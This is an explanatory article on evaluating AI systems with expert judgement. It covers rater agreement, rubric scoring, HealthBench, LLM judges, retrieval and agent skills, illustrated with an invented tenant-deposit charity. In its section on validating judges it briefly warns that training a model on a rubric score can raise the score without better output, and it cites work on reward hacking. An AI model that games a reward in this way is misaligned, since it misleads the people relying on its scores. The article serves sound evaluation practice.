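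The majority label matched the expert's more often when the raters were unanimous (78 of 81 comments, or 96.3%) than when they were split (28 of 39, or 71.8%). If the researchers had sent only the split comments to the expert and accepted the unanimous labels, the final labels would have matched the expert's on 117 of 120 comments, and the expert would have read only about a third of the comments.

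Asking volunteers to judge answers is a good way to save experts' time on tasks that need careful reading but no special knowledge. But volunteers could all make the same mistake about the spare key, just as six models could. The charity could ask volunteers whether a letter is clear and polite, and have someone who knows the law check the deadline.

Metz and colleagues likewise advise using domain experts for specialised tasks and letting them give feedback as instructions or descriptions. Experts are scarce and their time is expensive, so it makes little sense to collect only thumbs-up ratings from them.

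The wording of the question also affects how well raters agree. In an early trial, Hakimi and colleagues asked for a single overall verdict, and agreement was only 0.175 on a version of kappa for several raters. In the next trial, they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, and agreement was 0.49 on a closely related measure. The two trials were not a controlled comparison, but asking separately about a letter's date and tone would at least show the charity where its reviewers disagree.

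### When experts disagree

The TikTok study had only one expert, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined how often three certified psychiatrists agreed. After a 90-minute session practising the scoring together, each psychiatrist rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

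The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 indicates poor agreement. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors.

The raters agreed least on "boundaries", or how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of an AI system. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for this factor, below the 0 expected by chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. She said in an interview that she gave high marks only when the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. She gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that he gave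 a 4.

Disagreement also varied by topic. Ratings differed most on answers about hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points. Answers about suicidal thoughts were next, at 0.598, although the paper presents suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics. Ratings differed least on answers about ADHD, at 0.461.

These deviations of about half a point are smaller than the very low ICCs might suggest. This version of the ICC treats consistent differences in strictness as disagreement, so it would be lower if one psychiatrist always scored a point below another, even if both ranked the answers in the same order. It also falls when the answers are similar in quality, because there is little real variation to detect. Asking the psychiatrists to choose between pairs of answers would have removed the effect of strictness, but it would not have settled what an AI system should tell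 users about itself.

Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical philosophies. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. This explanation is convincing for boundaries, where the interviews closely match the scores. It is weaker elsewhere because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings.

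Experts' judgements of business proposals also seem hard to predict. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores nine experts had given the proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. With only a description of the task, the model matched an expert's score exactly between 2.3% and 33.8% of the time, depending on the expert. After fine-tuning on each expert's own scores, the range was 21.5% to 45.9%. These figures compare the model with each expert, so they are only indirect evidence of how far the experts differed from one another.

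The researchers also edited the model's weights to imitate each expert, using a description of the expert's background. When they added the expert's stated criteria, the model matched seven of the nine experts less closely, by up to 13.3 percentage points, and only one more closely. The experts may have been unable to state the criteria they really used, or may have rationalised their scores, since they described their criteria after scoring. The editing method may also have contributed, because researchers have mostly used such methods to change single facts. Experts' reasons were more useful to He and colleagues, who collected them case by case and used them to rewrite a labelling guide.

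### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

The case for averaging is that people get tired, misread things and use scales differently. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out. The gain follows a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

Reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For active listening, the psychiatrists' most reliable factor, r was 0.295 for a single rating and 0.556 for the average of three. Adding a fourth psychiatrist would raise it above 0.60, which counts as good under the same convention that treats values below 0.40 as poor. For boundaries, where r was 0.087, reaching that level would take 16 psychiatrists. Besides the cost, their average could be very stable yet sit halfway between requiring a disclaimer and not requiring one, a view that perhaps none of them holds.

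Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging experts' ratings is a policy choice that nobody has openly made. Averaging hides the difference between an answer that every expert finds mediocre and one that half find excellent and half find dangerous. Both might get a 3, but only the second needs a warning or a human reviewer. Jafari and colleagues also doubt that longer discussion would help, since it might only pressure experts to conform.

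A team that averages ratings should have several people judge the same sample and calculate agreement separately for each quality, because a single overall figure can hide strong disagreement about one of them. It should adjust for raters who are consistently strict, or ask raters to choose between answers instead of scoring them. It should not average answers to factual questions. If one lawyer gives a deadline as 15 March and another as 24 March, the average falls between 19 and 20 March, which is wrong under any reading of the law. The lawyers need to check the letter again to find the correct date.

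A team that preserves disagreement between judges should store each judgement with the judge's name and reason. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they begin, and sending the most contested cases to a person once the system is in use. If the team knows the setting, such as a crisis line, it could give more weight to experts whose approach suits it. The results from Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' stated criteria may not match how they score, so the team should check each expert's statement against their verdicts.

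Most teams will need to do both, depending on what the disagreement is about. In the kappa example, the two lawyers disagreed on 25 drafts. Suppose a colleague reviews these with the lawyers. In seven, one lawyer had missed a date or a key, and she changes her verdict. In another six, neither can give much of a reason, so a third lawyer decides. The remaining 12 all threaten the landlord with a tribunal claim in the first letter. One lawyer thinks this gets deposits back faster, and the other thinks it makes landlords more stubborn.

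A third vote on those 12 would only show which side the third lawyer took. The charity could check its old cases to see which kind of letter got more deposits back, or its director could choose a policy for first letters. The lawyers could then judge whether each draft followed that policy, and they would probably agree much more often.

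## Grading free-form and structured answers

Once the charity's director has settled the policy on first letters, the lawyers can finish grading their 100 drafts. But they would have to start again whenever somebody changed the model or its instructions. To reuse their judgement, the charity can record what a right answer contains and have a program compare each new draft with that record. How well this works depends mostly on the form of the answer.

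### Exact match

Suppose the model has to fill in a field called "deadline" as well as write the letter. A lawyer works out the correct date for 100 old letters, and a program compares the model's dates with hers. Under exact match, an answer scores 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and the model's score is the average. The test takes almost no effort to repeat and gives the same result whoever runs it. It works best on a field with a short list of permitted values, such as "count from end of tenancy", "count from last key" and "ask about keys first". If the model can type anything, a correct date written as "24/3" scores 0 when the reference answer is "24 March".

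A correct letter can be worded in many ways. "Your landlord has until 24 March" and "He has 14 days from 10 March, when he got the key" give the same deadline. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built from German public law exams, also starts from the premise that adequate legal answers may differ substantially in wording. Another difficulty is that a single clause can make a letter wrong. If a 100-word draft gives 15 March but otherwise matches the lawyer's version, 99 of its words are the same as hers, so a score based on shared words would rate it nearly perfect.

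Exact match has limits even for a structured field. It treats 23 March and 15 March as equally wrong, although the earlier date would lead the tenant to demand her money nine days too soon. It also doesn't check whether the model reached a date for the right reason. If only five of the 100 letters involve a late key, a model that lacks the key exception can still score 95%. If the lawyer gets the date wrong, a correct answer scores 0. The score covers only the field, so the letter below it could be rude or contradict it.

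Yang, Chen and colleagues (*JudgmentBench*, 2026) observe that early legal benchmarks mostly used fixed labels, multiple-choice options or reference answers, and so treated matching a predefined answer as a proxy for quality. Much professional work has no predefined answer. Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (*DOLOMITES*, 2024) asked 266 people in 25 fields, each with formal training and at least three years' experience, to describe writing tasks they do regularly. The researchers kept 519 tasks, including drafting a legal opinion and planning a course of physical therapy. Other experts in the same fields judged that about 76% of the tasks were likely to be part of an expert's work and that about 61% would take between an hour and a week.

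The Dolomites tasks have some structure, since each specifies the sections an expert starts from and the sections she has to produce, nearly three of each on average. But the sections contain prose, so exact match can confirm at most that they are present. To make test cases, the researchers had a language model draft examples from web documents, and the expert who had described the task then corrected them, which produced 1,857 examples for comparison. According to Malaviya and colleagues, conventional automatic measures of text are not designed to capture expert knowledge, so grading remains unsolved even with these examples.

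### Writing and scoring a rubric

A grader using a rubric checks each weighted criterion separately. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics that people wrote for 1,147 pairs of answers, following rules that would also suit the charity. Each rubric had two to ten yes/no criteria, each testing one thing. Two people each wrote a version independently, without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and removed anything subjective, redundant or contradictory.

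The criteria need to be specific. A criterion such as "Explains the deadline well" leaves each grader to decide what "well" means. *ExecRubrics* (2026), citing earlier research on assessment, warns that graders apply vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on their overall impression. The criterion "Gives 24 March as the deadline" avoids both problems, but it works for only one letter.

The usual score is:

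Score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ positive points available

Suppose the charity's rubric gives 5 points for stating the 14-day rule and 3 points for saying what to do next, and deducts 4 points for a wrong exception. A draft reads: "Your landlord must return your deposit within 14 days of the end of your tenancy. If you kept a key, you lose the deposit." The draft earns 5 points for the rule and none for what to do next, and loses 4 for the wrong exception about the key. The maximum is 8 points, so it scores (5 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.125.

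A blank page would score 0, so telling a tenant that she has lost her deposit scores slightly higher than telling her nothing, which the lawyers surely did not intend. A penalty of 10 would lower the draft's score to −0.625. The software described in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) limits scores to the range from 0 to 1, so it would raise this score to 0, and the harmful draft would tie with the blank page. If an error is bad enough, it is safer to reject the draft whatever else it gets right. In PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents on medical records described in *InclusionMed* (2026), a run similarly succeeds only if it passes both the automatic checks and the rubric.

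Some researchers change the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding penalties and includes the penalty points in the denominator. The draft would then score 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42, and the blank page 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.33. Rubric scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same criteria and formula.

The charity's rubric also has no criterion for the key exception, which is a worse fault than its weights. A draft that includes the 14-day rule and the advice to write to the landlord but omits the exception scores 8 out of 8, even though the tenant who returned her spare key on 10 March would work out the wrong deadline from it. The lawyers need to add the missing criterion.

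### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional, according to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for grading the model's next reply, 48,562 in all. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals and global health. The criteria fall under five headings: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and following instructions.

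*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces the rubric for a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. Nine of the 14 criteria award a total of 75 points, including 10 for saying that staff will arrange an urgent transfer and 8 for explaining the common complications. The other five each deduct 10 points. One penalises advice to use manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself, and another penalises advice to pull strongly on the baby's head if the shoulders are stuck. An answer that earned every positive point but included the advice about pulling would still score 65 ÷ 75, or 0.87.

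No team of physicians could grade every new model on so many criteria, so OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to judge whether an answer met each criterion. A language model that grades language model output is called an LLM judge. To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 yes/no verdicts from 186 of the project's 262 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

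The check used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. F1 for "met" is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of "met" verdicts the judge got right, FP the number it gave wrongly and FN the number it missed. F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts. Its macro F1 would be only 0.435, because it would score 0 on "not met".

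GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. The physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. This result is reasonable but has two limits. First, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and nearly all cases had only two graders, so there was often no majority verdict to compare the judge with. Second, the check covered only 34 consensus criteria that recur across many conversations. It provides little evidence of how well the judge applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, such as the one about pulling on the baby's head.

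Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why the physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This suggests that graders need complete case details more than easy cases, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Consistent differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed far more in strictness, but they rated broad qualities on a five-point scale, which probably leaves more room for personal standards than yes/no questions about specific content.

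HealthBench now has three companion versions. HealthBench Hard is a more difficult selection, and HealthBench Consensus uses only the consensus criteria. HealthBench Professional, the newest, has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' own work. The table gives scores out of 100 from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company corrected on 22 September.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
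|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These scores are adjusted for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate below 2,000. The adjustment can change the ranking. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 before adjustment and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9, but GPT-5.5's answers were about a third longer.

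OpenAI believes that the strongest models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the original HealthBench, where grading errors hide any further progress, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. If there is a ceiling near 58 out of 100, many of the remaining points must depend on grading errors or on criteria that a good answer need not meet, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 42% of the medical advice is wrong.

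HealthBench Professional shows more progress, but its scores need careful interpretation. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in models, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. At launch, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0, while answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. A physician writing to a colleague may also leave out things the colleague already knows, which loses points under a rubric that rewards mentioning them. The gap therefore shows that the model met more of the rubric criteria, but not that clinicians made better decisions with its answers.

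Other fields have adopted rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric benchmarks, lists one with 12,337 expert-written criteria for Chinese legal tasks and another with 15,656 criteria for financial research. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number of them.

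### Rubrics compared with choosing between drafts

A rubric can be accurate on every criterion and still not show which of two drafts is better. Yang and colleagues tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 commercial law tasks, such as drafting an email that explains a contract's restrictions to a client. For each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote drafts at three intended levels of quality, with instructions that varied their depth, precision and nuance. The lawyers either scored the drafts using a rubric written by other legal experts or compared two drafts at a time.

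Lawyers who compared drafts chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half, which is barely better than chance. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The paper also reports that comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rubrics. These correlations overstate the difference for a single judgement, because they pool many lawyers' judgements and rank only three levels per task.

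When the researchers compared drafts one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Most criteria covered content that all or none of the drafts included. The drafts differed in depth and nuance, which the rubrics may not have been designed to measure, so rubrics that covered these qualities might have worked better.

The comparisons also had a weakness, because the better drafts tended to be longer. The researchers therefore had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker draft was longer. Under their assumptions, about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since careful legal analysis takes space, but some lawyers may have picked drafts just because they were longer.

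This is a reason for the charity to use both methods. A rubric can catch a wrong deadline or a missing next step and record which error occurred. If two versions of the system both pass, the lawyers can compare pairs of letters, one from each version and ideally similar in length.

### How well LLM judges agree with experts

Judges seem to do best on narrow questions. *LexRubric* (2026), the Chinese legal benchmark, compared the judge Qwen3.6-27B with three legal experts on individual criteria. The judge agreed with the experts 79.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.589. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' college chemistry answers met specific yes/no criteria. It matched the human grades on 78.0% of the decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older and much smaller model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on graded answers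 reached 86.8%, so expert grades may improve grading more than a stronger general-purpose judge would.

Agreement about overall quality looks weaker. In the study of commercial law, Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade the drafts. Its rankings correlated with the lawyers' at 0.200 on average when both used rubrics and 0.375 when both compared drafts. The correlations were higher for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.242 and 0.611, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge.

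Research on LLM judges in medicine is growing quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found seven studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, reports that on complex reasoning tasks models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This kind of result, which people often cite in favour of LLM judges, is weak evidence for them if physicians agree poorly with each other on the task.

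Judges also have known biases:

- They can favour an option because of where it appears in a list, so Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the options.
- They can be lenient. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash scored answers too high on average. It also recognised only 14% of the answers labelled as too long, against 70% of those labelled as too short.
- They can let one quality influence their verdict on another. Asking about each criterion in a separate request reduces this.
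- They can prefer answers from their own family of models. *GPBam* uses three judges from different developers, and cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models agreed better with expert marks than the best single model did.

*RubricBench* shows how badly appearance can mislead a judge. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, most judges chose the better answer only 40% to 50% of the time. Judges should do better on ordinary drafts, since these pairs were meant to be misleading. But the drafts the charity most needs to catch are misleading in the same way, such as a fluent letter with a wrong deadline.

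*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the wording of the criteria alone predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance. The paper treats this as a warning about the judge, but some of this predictability may be harmless. If most answers fail a demanding criterion, a guess of "not met" will usually be right. In HealthBench, the criterion also explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts. The result would be more worrying if the judge's verdicts were much easier to predict than the experts'.

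### Rubrics written by models

Experts take a long time to write rubrics for every case, so some systems have a model write them. In *RubricBench*, these systems chose the better answer about 58% of the time. Giving judges human-written rubrics instead raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models were good at checking explicit instructions but poor at working out unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

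Dhole tested rubric writing on HealthBench with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. Based on a measure of similarity between criteria, the rubrics that the model wrote without examples missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of the model's criteria matched none of the physicians'. Giving the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions as examples lowered both figures to about 41%, although the model repeated itself more. An LLM judge then graded physicians' answers with each set of rubrics. Scores from the rubrics written without examples had a rank correlation of 0.426 with scores from the physicians' rubrics, and the examples raised this to 0.545.

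The rubric that Qwen wrote unaided for the woman in labour penalises good behaviour, an error that the paper does not discuss. All five of its negative criteria do this. For example, an answer loses 5 points if it "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The negative criteria add up to −17 and the positive criteria to 17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0. This kind of mistake may help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the unaided rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own. In the rubric written with the 20 examples, only one of the five penalties had this error.

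An expert would immediately notice a reversed penalty, but a missing criterion is harder to spot. A model writing a rubric from the charity's website would include the 14-day rule but leave out the key exception, and a lawyer skimming the sensible-looking list might approve it. Experts' checks of a model's revisions did little to improve He and colleagues' labelling guide, so the lawyers should write their own criteria first, from real cases, and then check the model's list for anything they forgot.

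### Validating a judge before relying on it

A judge that agrees with experts on medical questions may not agree with the charity's lawyers about deposits. The charity can check by comparing the judge's grades with its lawyers' grades on a sample of answers.

1. Collect drafts from the system the judge will grade, including rare cases such as late keys and shared tenancies. Leave out any draft that helped to shape the rubric.
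2. Have two lawyers who didn't write the rubric grade every criterion separately, without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. A third lawyer settles the disagreements.
3. Calculate the two lawyers' agreement on each criterion before looking at the judge. *LiveMedBench* (2026) does this with two physicians and 50 cases. If the lawyers don't agree on a criterion, rewrite it.
4. Use part of the sample to improve the judge's instructions and keep the rest for one final test.
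5. Choose the pass mark before running that test, and apply it to each criterion.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers one possible pass mark. Three senior physicians graded 159 answers, and the researchers compared each physician with the other two, calling in a fourth when those two disagreed. The judge passed if its macro F1 was at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. Comparing the judge with individual experts is sensible, but a judge can pass the confidence interval test more easily when researchers collect less evidence, because a small sample gives a wide interval. The charity could instead require the bottom of the interval to be above its pass mark.

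A judge with a good average score can also miss dangerous errors. In an invented test of 100 drafts, ten give the wrong deadline. The judge catches four of them, misses six, and wrongly flags one of the 90 correct drafts. It still agrees with the lawyers on 93 drafts, and its macro F1 is about 0.75, higher than GPT-4.1's on HealthBench. For any criterion where a mistake could harm a tenant, the charity should limit the share of errors the judge may miss.

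Estimating that share takes more than ten wrong drafts. Even if a judge catches all 30 wrong drafts in a test, it might miss one in ten in general, since a judge with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If the charity doesn't have enough wrong drafts, a lawyer can make some by changing the date in good drafts or adding a false exception to them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the results for the two kinds should stay separate.

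The charity can check the judge for other signs of failure without more expert grading. It can run the judge several times on the same drafts and see whether the verdicts change. *BenGER* (2026), a German legal benchmark, runs its judge three times and compares it with five others. The charity can also add two paragraphs of polite filler to a letter, which shouldn't raise its score. Or it can give the judge a letter about a broken boiler and ask whether the letter states the 14-day rule. If the judge says yes, it is probably responding to the criterion's wording and not to the letter.

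Changing the judge can also change the conclusion. When Rao and Callison-Burch graded AI research tools, Google's scored significantly higher than OpenAI's with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, but not with Gemini 3 Flash. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. The charity could read the judges' explanations where they disagree, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

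Some checks don't need an LLM judge. If the model puts its deadline in a separate field, a program can compare that date with the lawyer's, and the judge only has to decide whether the letter gives the same date. The charity should still have a lawyer grade a few random letters each month, and repeat the full test whenever it changes the judge, the rubric or the kind of letter it handles. Regular checks matter even more if developers use the rubric score to train the model, because training can raise the score without improving the letters.

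## Giving the model expert knowledge at the time of use

The charity's lawyers now have a written rule for deposit deadlines and a way to test drafts against it. The simplest way to give the model the rule is to paste it into the instructions for every letter. This works well when everything the model needs fits on a few pages. But if the charity also has 400 pages of guidance on repairs, rent increases and evictions, sending all of it with every letter would be expensive. Most of it would also be irrelevant to any one tenant, so the system needs a way to select the relevant pages.

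### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Retrieval-augmented generation makes this selection with a search. Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024) built a fairly standard system of this kind in *STACKFEED*, and its settings help show how the method works. An expert can improve the result at each of the five steps.

A program splits the documents into passages called chunks. Gupta and colleagues allowed up to 7,500 tokens per chunk because their indexing model accepted at most 8,191. A careless split could put the 14-day rule at the end of one chunk and the key exception at the start of the next, and a search could then return the rule without the exception. A lawyer can mark text that must stay together.

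**Indexing.** An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Gupta and colleagues used lists of 3,072 numbers. Before this step, the lawyers can add information the text lacks, such as a rule's start and end dates and the words tenants use. Otherwise, a tenant who writes about a "fob" may have trouble finding guidance about "keys".

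**Searching.** When a letter arrives, the embedding model converts it too, and the program ranks the chunks by their cosine similarity to the letter:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in list a. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. In an invented example, each list has only two numbers, the first for deposits and the second for keys. A letter that is mostly about a deposit but mentions a key might be (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity is 0.96 to the chunk with the 14-day rule, at (1, 0), and 0.80 to the chunk with the key exception, at (0.6, 0.8). If three other chunks about deposits score 0.85 and the system takes the top four, the model does not receive the exception.

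The lawyers can expose this problem by going through old letters and naming the passage each reply needs. The charity can then count how often the search finds that passage. A second search may also help. For programming questions, Gupta and colleagues had the model write a first attempt, then searched again using the question and the attempt. The charity could have the model list the facts in a letter, including "tenant still had a key", and search for each one separately.

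**Placing passages in the context.** The system adds the best passages to the tenant's letter. Gupta and colleagues stopped at 18,000 tokens and dropped the lowest-ranked passages, because language models tended to use long contexts poorly. The lawyers can decide which source prevails when two conflict. They can also include a passage with every deposit letter, regardless of the search, which would be sensible for the key exception.

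**Answering with citations.** The model cites a passage for each claim in its reply. A caseworker can then check a deadline against one paragraph instead of the whole collection. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the cited passage, but not that the passage supports the claim. Citations also don't reveal omissions, so a draft that gives the wrong date of 15 March could still cite the 14-day rule accurately. The lawyers could therefore require two citations for every deadline, one for the end date and one for the return of the keys.

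### Which repair gains most

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three causes of error in these systems. The search may select the wrong documents, the model may reason badly from the right ones, or the documents themselves may be wrong or incomplete. A charity with limited time needs to know which of these to fix first.

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 85% of letters. The model gives the correct deadline 94% of the time when it has that passage and 30% of the time when it doesn't (all invented numbers). Its overall accuracy is:

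0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.799 + 0.045 = 0.844, or 84.4%

| Repair | Overall accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | – |
| The model never makes a mistake when it has the right passage | 89.5% | 5.1 points |
| The search always finds the right passage | 94.0% | 9.6 points |

Perfecting the search would raise overall accuracy almost twice as much as perfecting the model's use of what it finds, because the search can improve by 15 percentage points and the model's use of the right passage by only six. This larger room for improvement outweighs the smaller gain per point. Each extra point of successful searches adds 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64 points to overall accuracy, while each extra point of accuracy with the right passage adds 0.85. If the search already succeeded 97% of the time, the charity would gain more by improving the model's use of the passage.

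The system could also pass a letter to a caseworker when it finds no suitable passage. If it recognised every failed search, wrong deadlines would fall from 15.6% of letters to 5.1%, and caseworkers would write 15% of the replies. In practice, it would miss some failures, because the 14-day rule looks like a suitable passage for a letter about a late key.

The calculation assumes that the model would do as well on the letters where the search now fails as it does on the rest, but those letters may be harder. The charity can check by pasting the right passage into them by hand and counting how many answers improve.

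### Skills

Retrieved passages mostly supply facts, but the lawyers also follow a procedure. They take the end date from the tenancy agreement, find out about everyone's keys and only then calculate a deadline. A short procedure can go in the model's standing instructions. A longer procedure, or one of many, can go in a skill.

Skills are for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as file search and computer programs over many steps. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. According to *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent first sees only the name and a short description of each installed skill. If a skill seems useful for the task, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens the other files as needed. The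 charity could therefore install 50 skills, and a task that needs one would not fill the context with the full instructions for the other 49. However, a poor description can stop the agent from opening the right skill.

### How much skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and office work. In one condition the agent received only the task, and in the other it could also open skills that people had selected and checked. The task never specified which skill to use. The latest version covers 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs.

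A test script checked the files the agent had produced, and the run passed only if every check succeeded. Li and colleagues avoided LLM judges so that the same output would always get the same grade. This limits the benchmark to work whose result a program can check, such as a spreadsheet or a calculation, and excludes most of what makes a letter to a tenant good.

Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, but by very different amounts.

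| Model and harness | Without skills | With curated skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 |

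The two rows for Claude Opus 4.7 show that the harness matters as well as the model. Gains also varied by subject, averaging 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the usual procedures. The largest gains came from specialist methods the agents didn't use unprompted. One task was to find which river monitoring stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents used improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that gave the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and explained how to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

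The average gain is probably higher than most organisations should expect. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also chose skills from the top quarter on their own quality scale. These averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills. Even with good skills, agents failed about half the time.

### What a good skill contains

Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found five recurring features in their skills:

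- a script that is ready to run, with sensible default settings
- the right source of data and its known quirks
- the exact file format required
- a condition that any correct answer must satisfy
- a description specific enough for the agent to recognise when to use the skill.

The third and fourth features matched things the test scripts checked, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent how its work will be marked. This makes high scores easier to reach than on tasks with unstated standards, but it isn't necessarily a flaw, since an employer also wants the file in the right format.

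Short skills seemed to work better than long ones. Tasks with compact instructions gained 19.0 points, those with standard-length instructions 21.5, those with detailed instructions 14.5, and those with the most comprehensive instructions 0.7. However, the groups contain different tasks, the last group has only five, and nobody tested whether shortening a long skill improves results on the same task.

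Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to instructions that prescribe one heavy procedure without saying when to avoid it or offering a simpler alternative. Including both is sensible advice, but the evidence that skills caused harm is weak. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, a difference of four runs out of the 54 per task in each condition, which could easily be chance.

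A deposit skill for the charity might look like this (invented, like the law behind it):

*Description: Works out when a landlord must return a deposit. Use for any letter about a late or missing deposit, even if the tenant does not ask for a date.*

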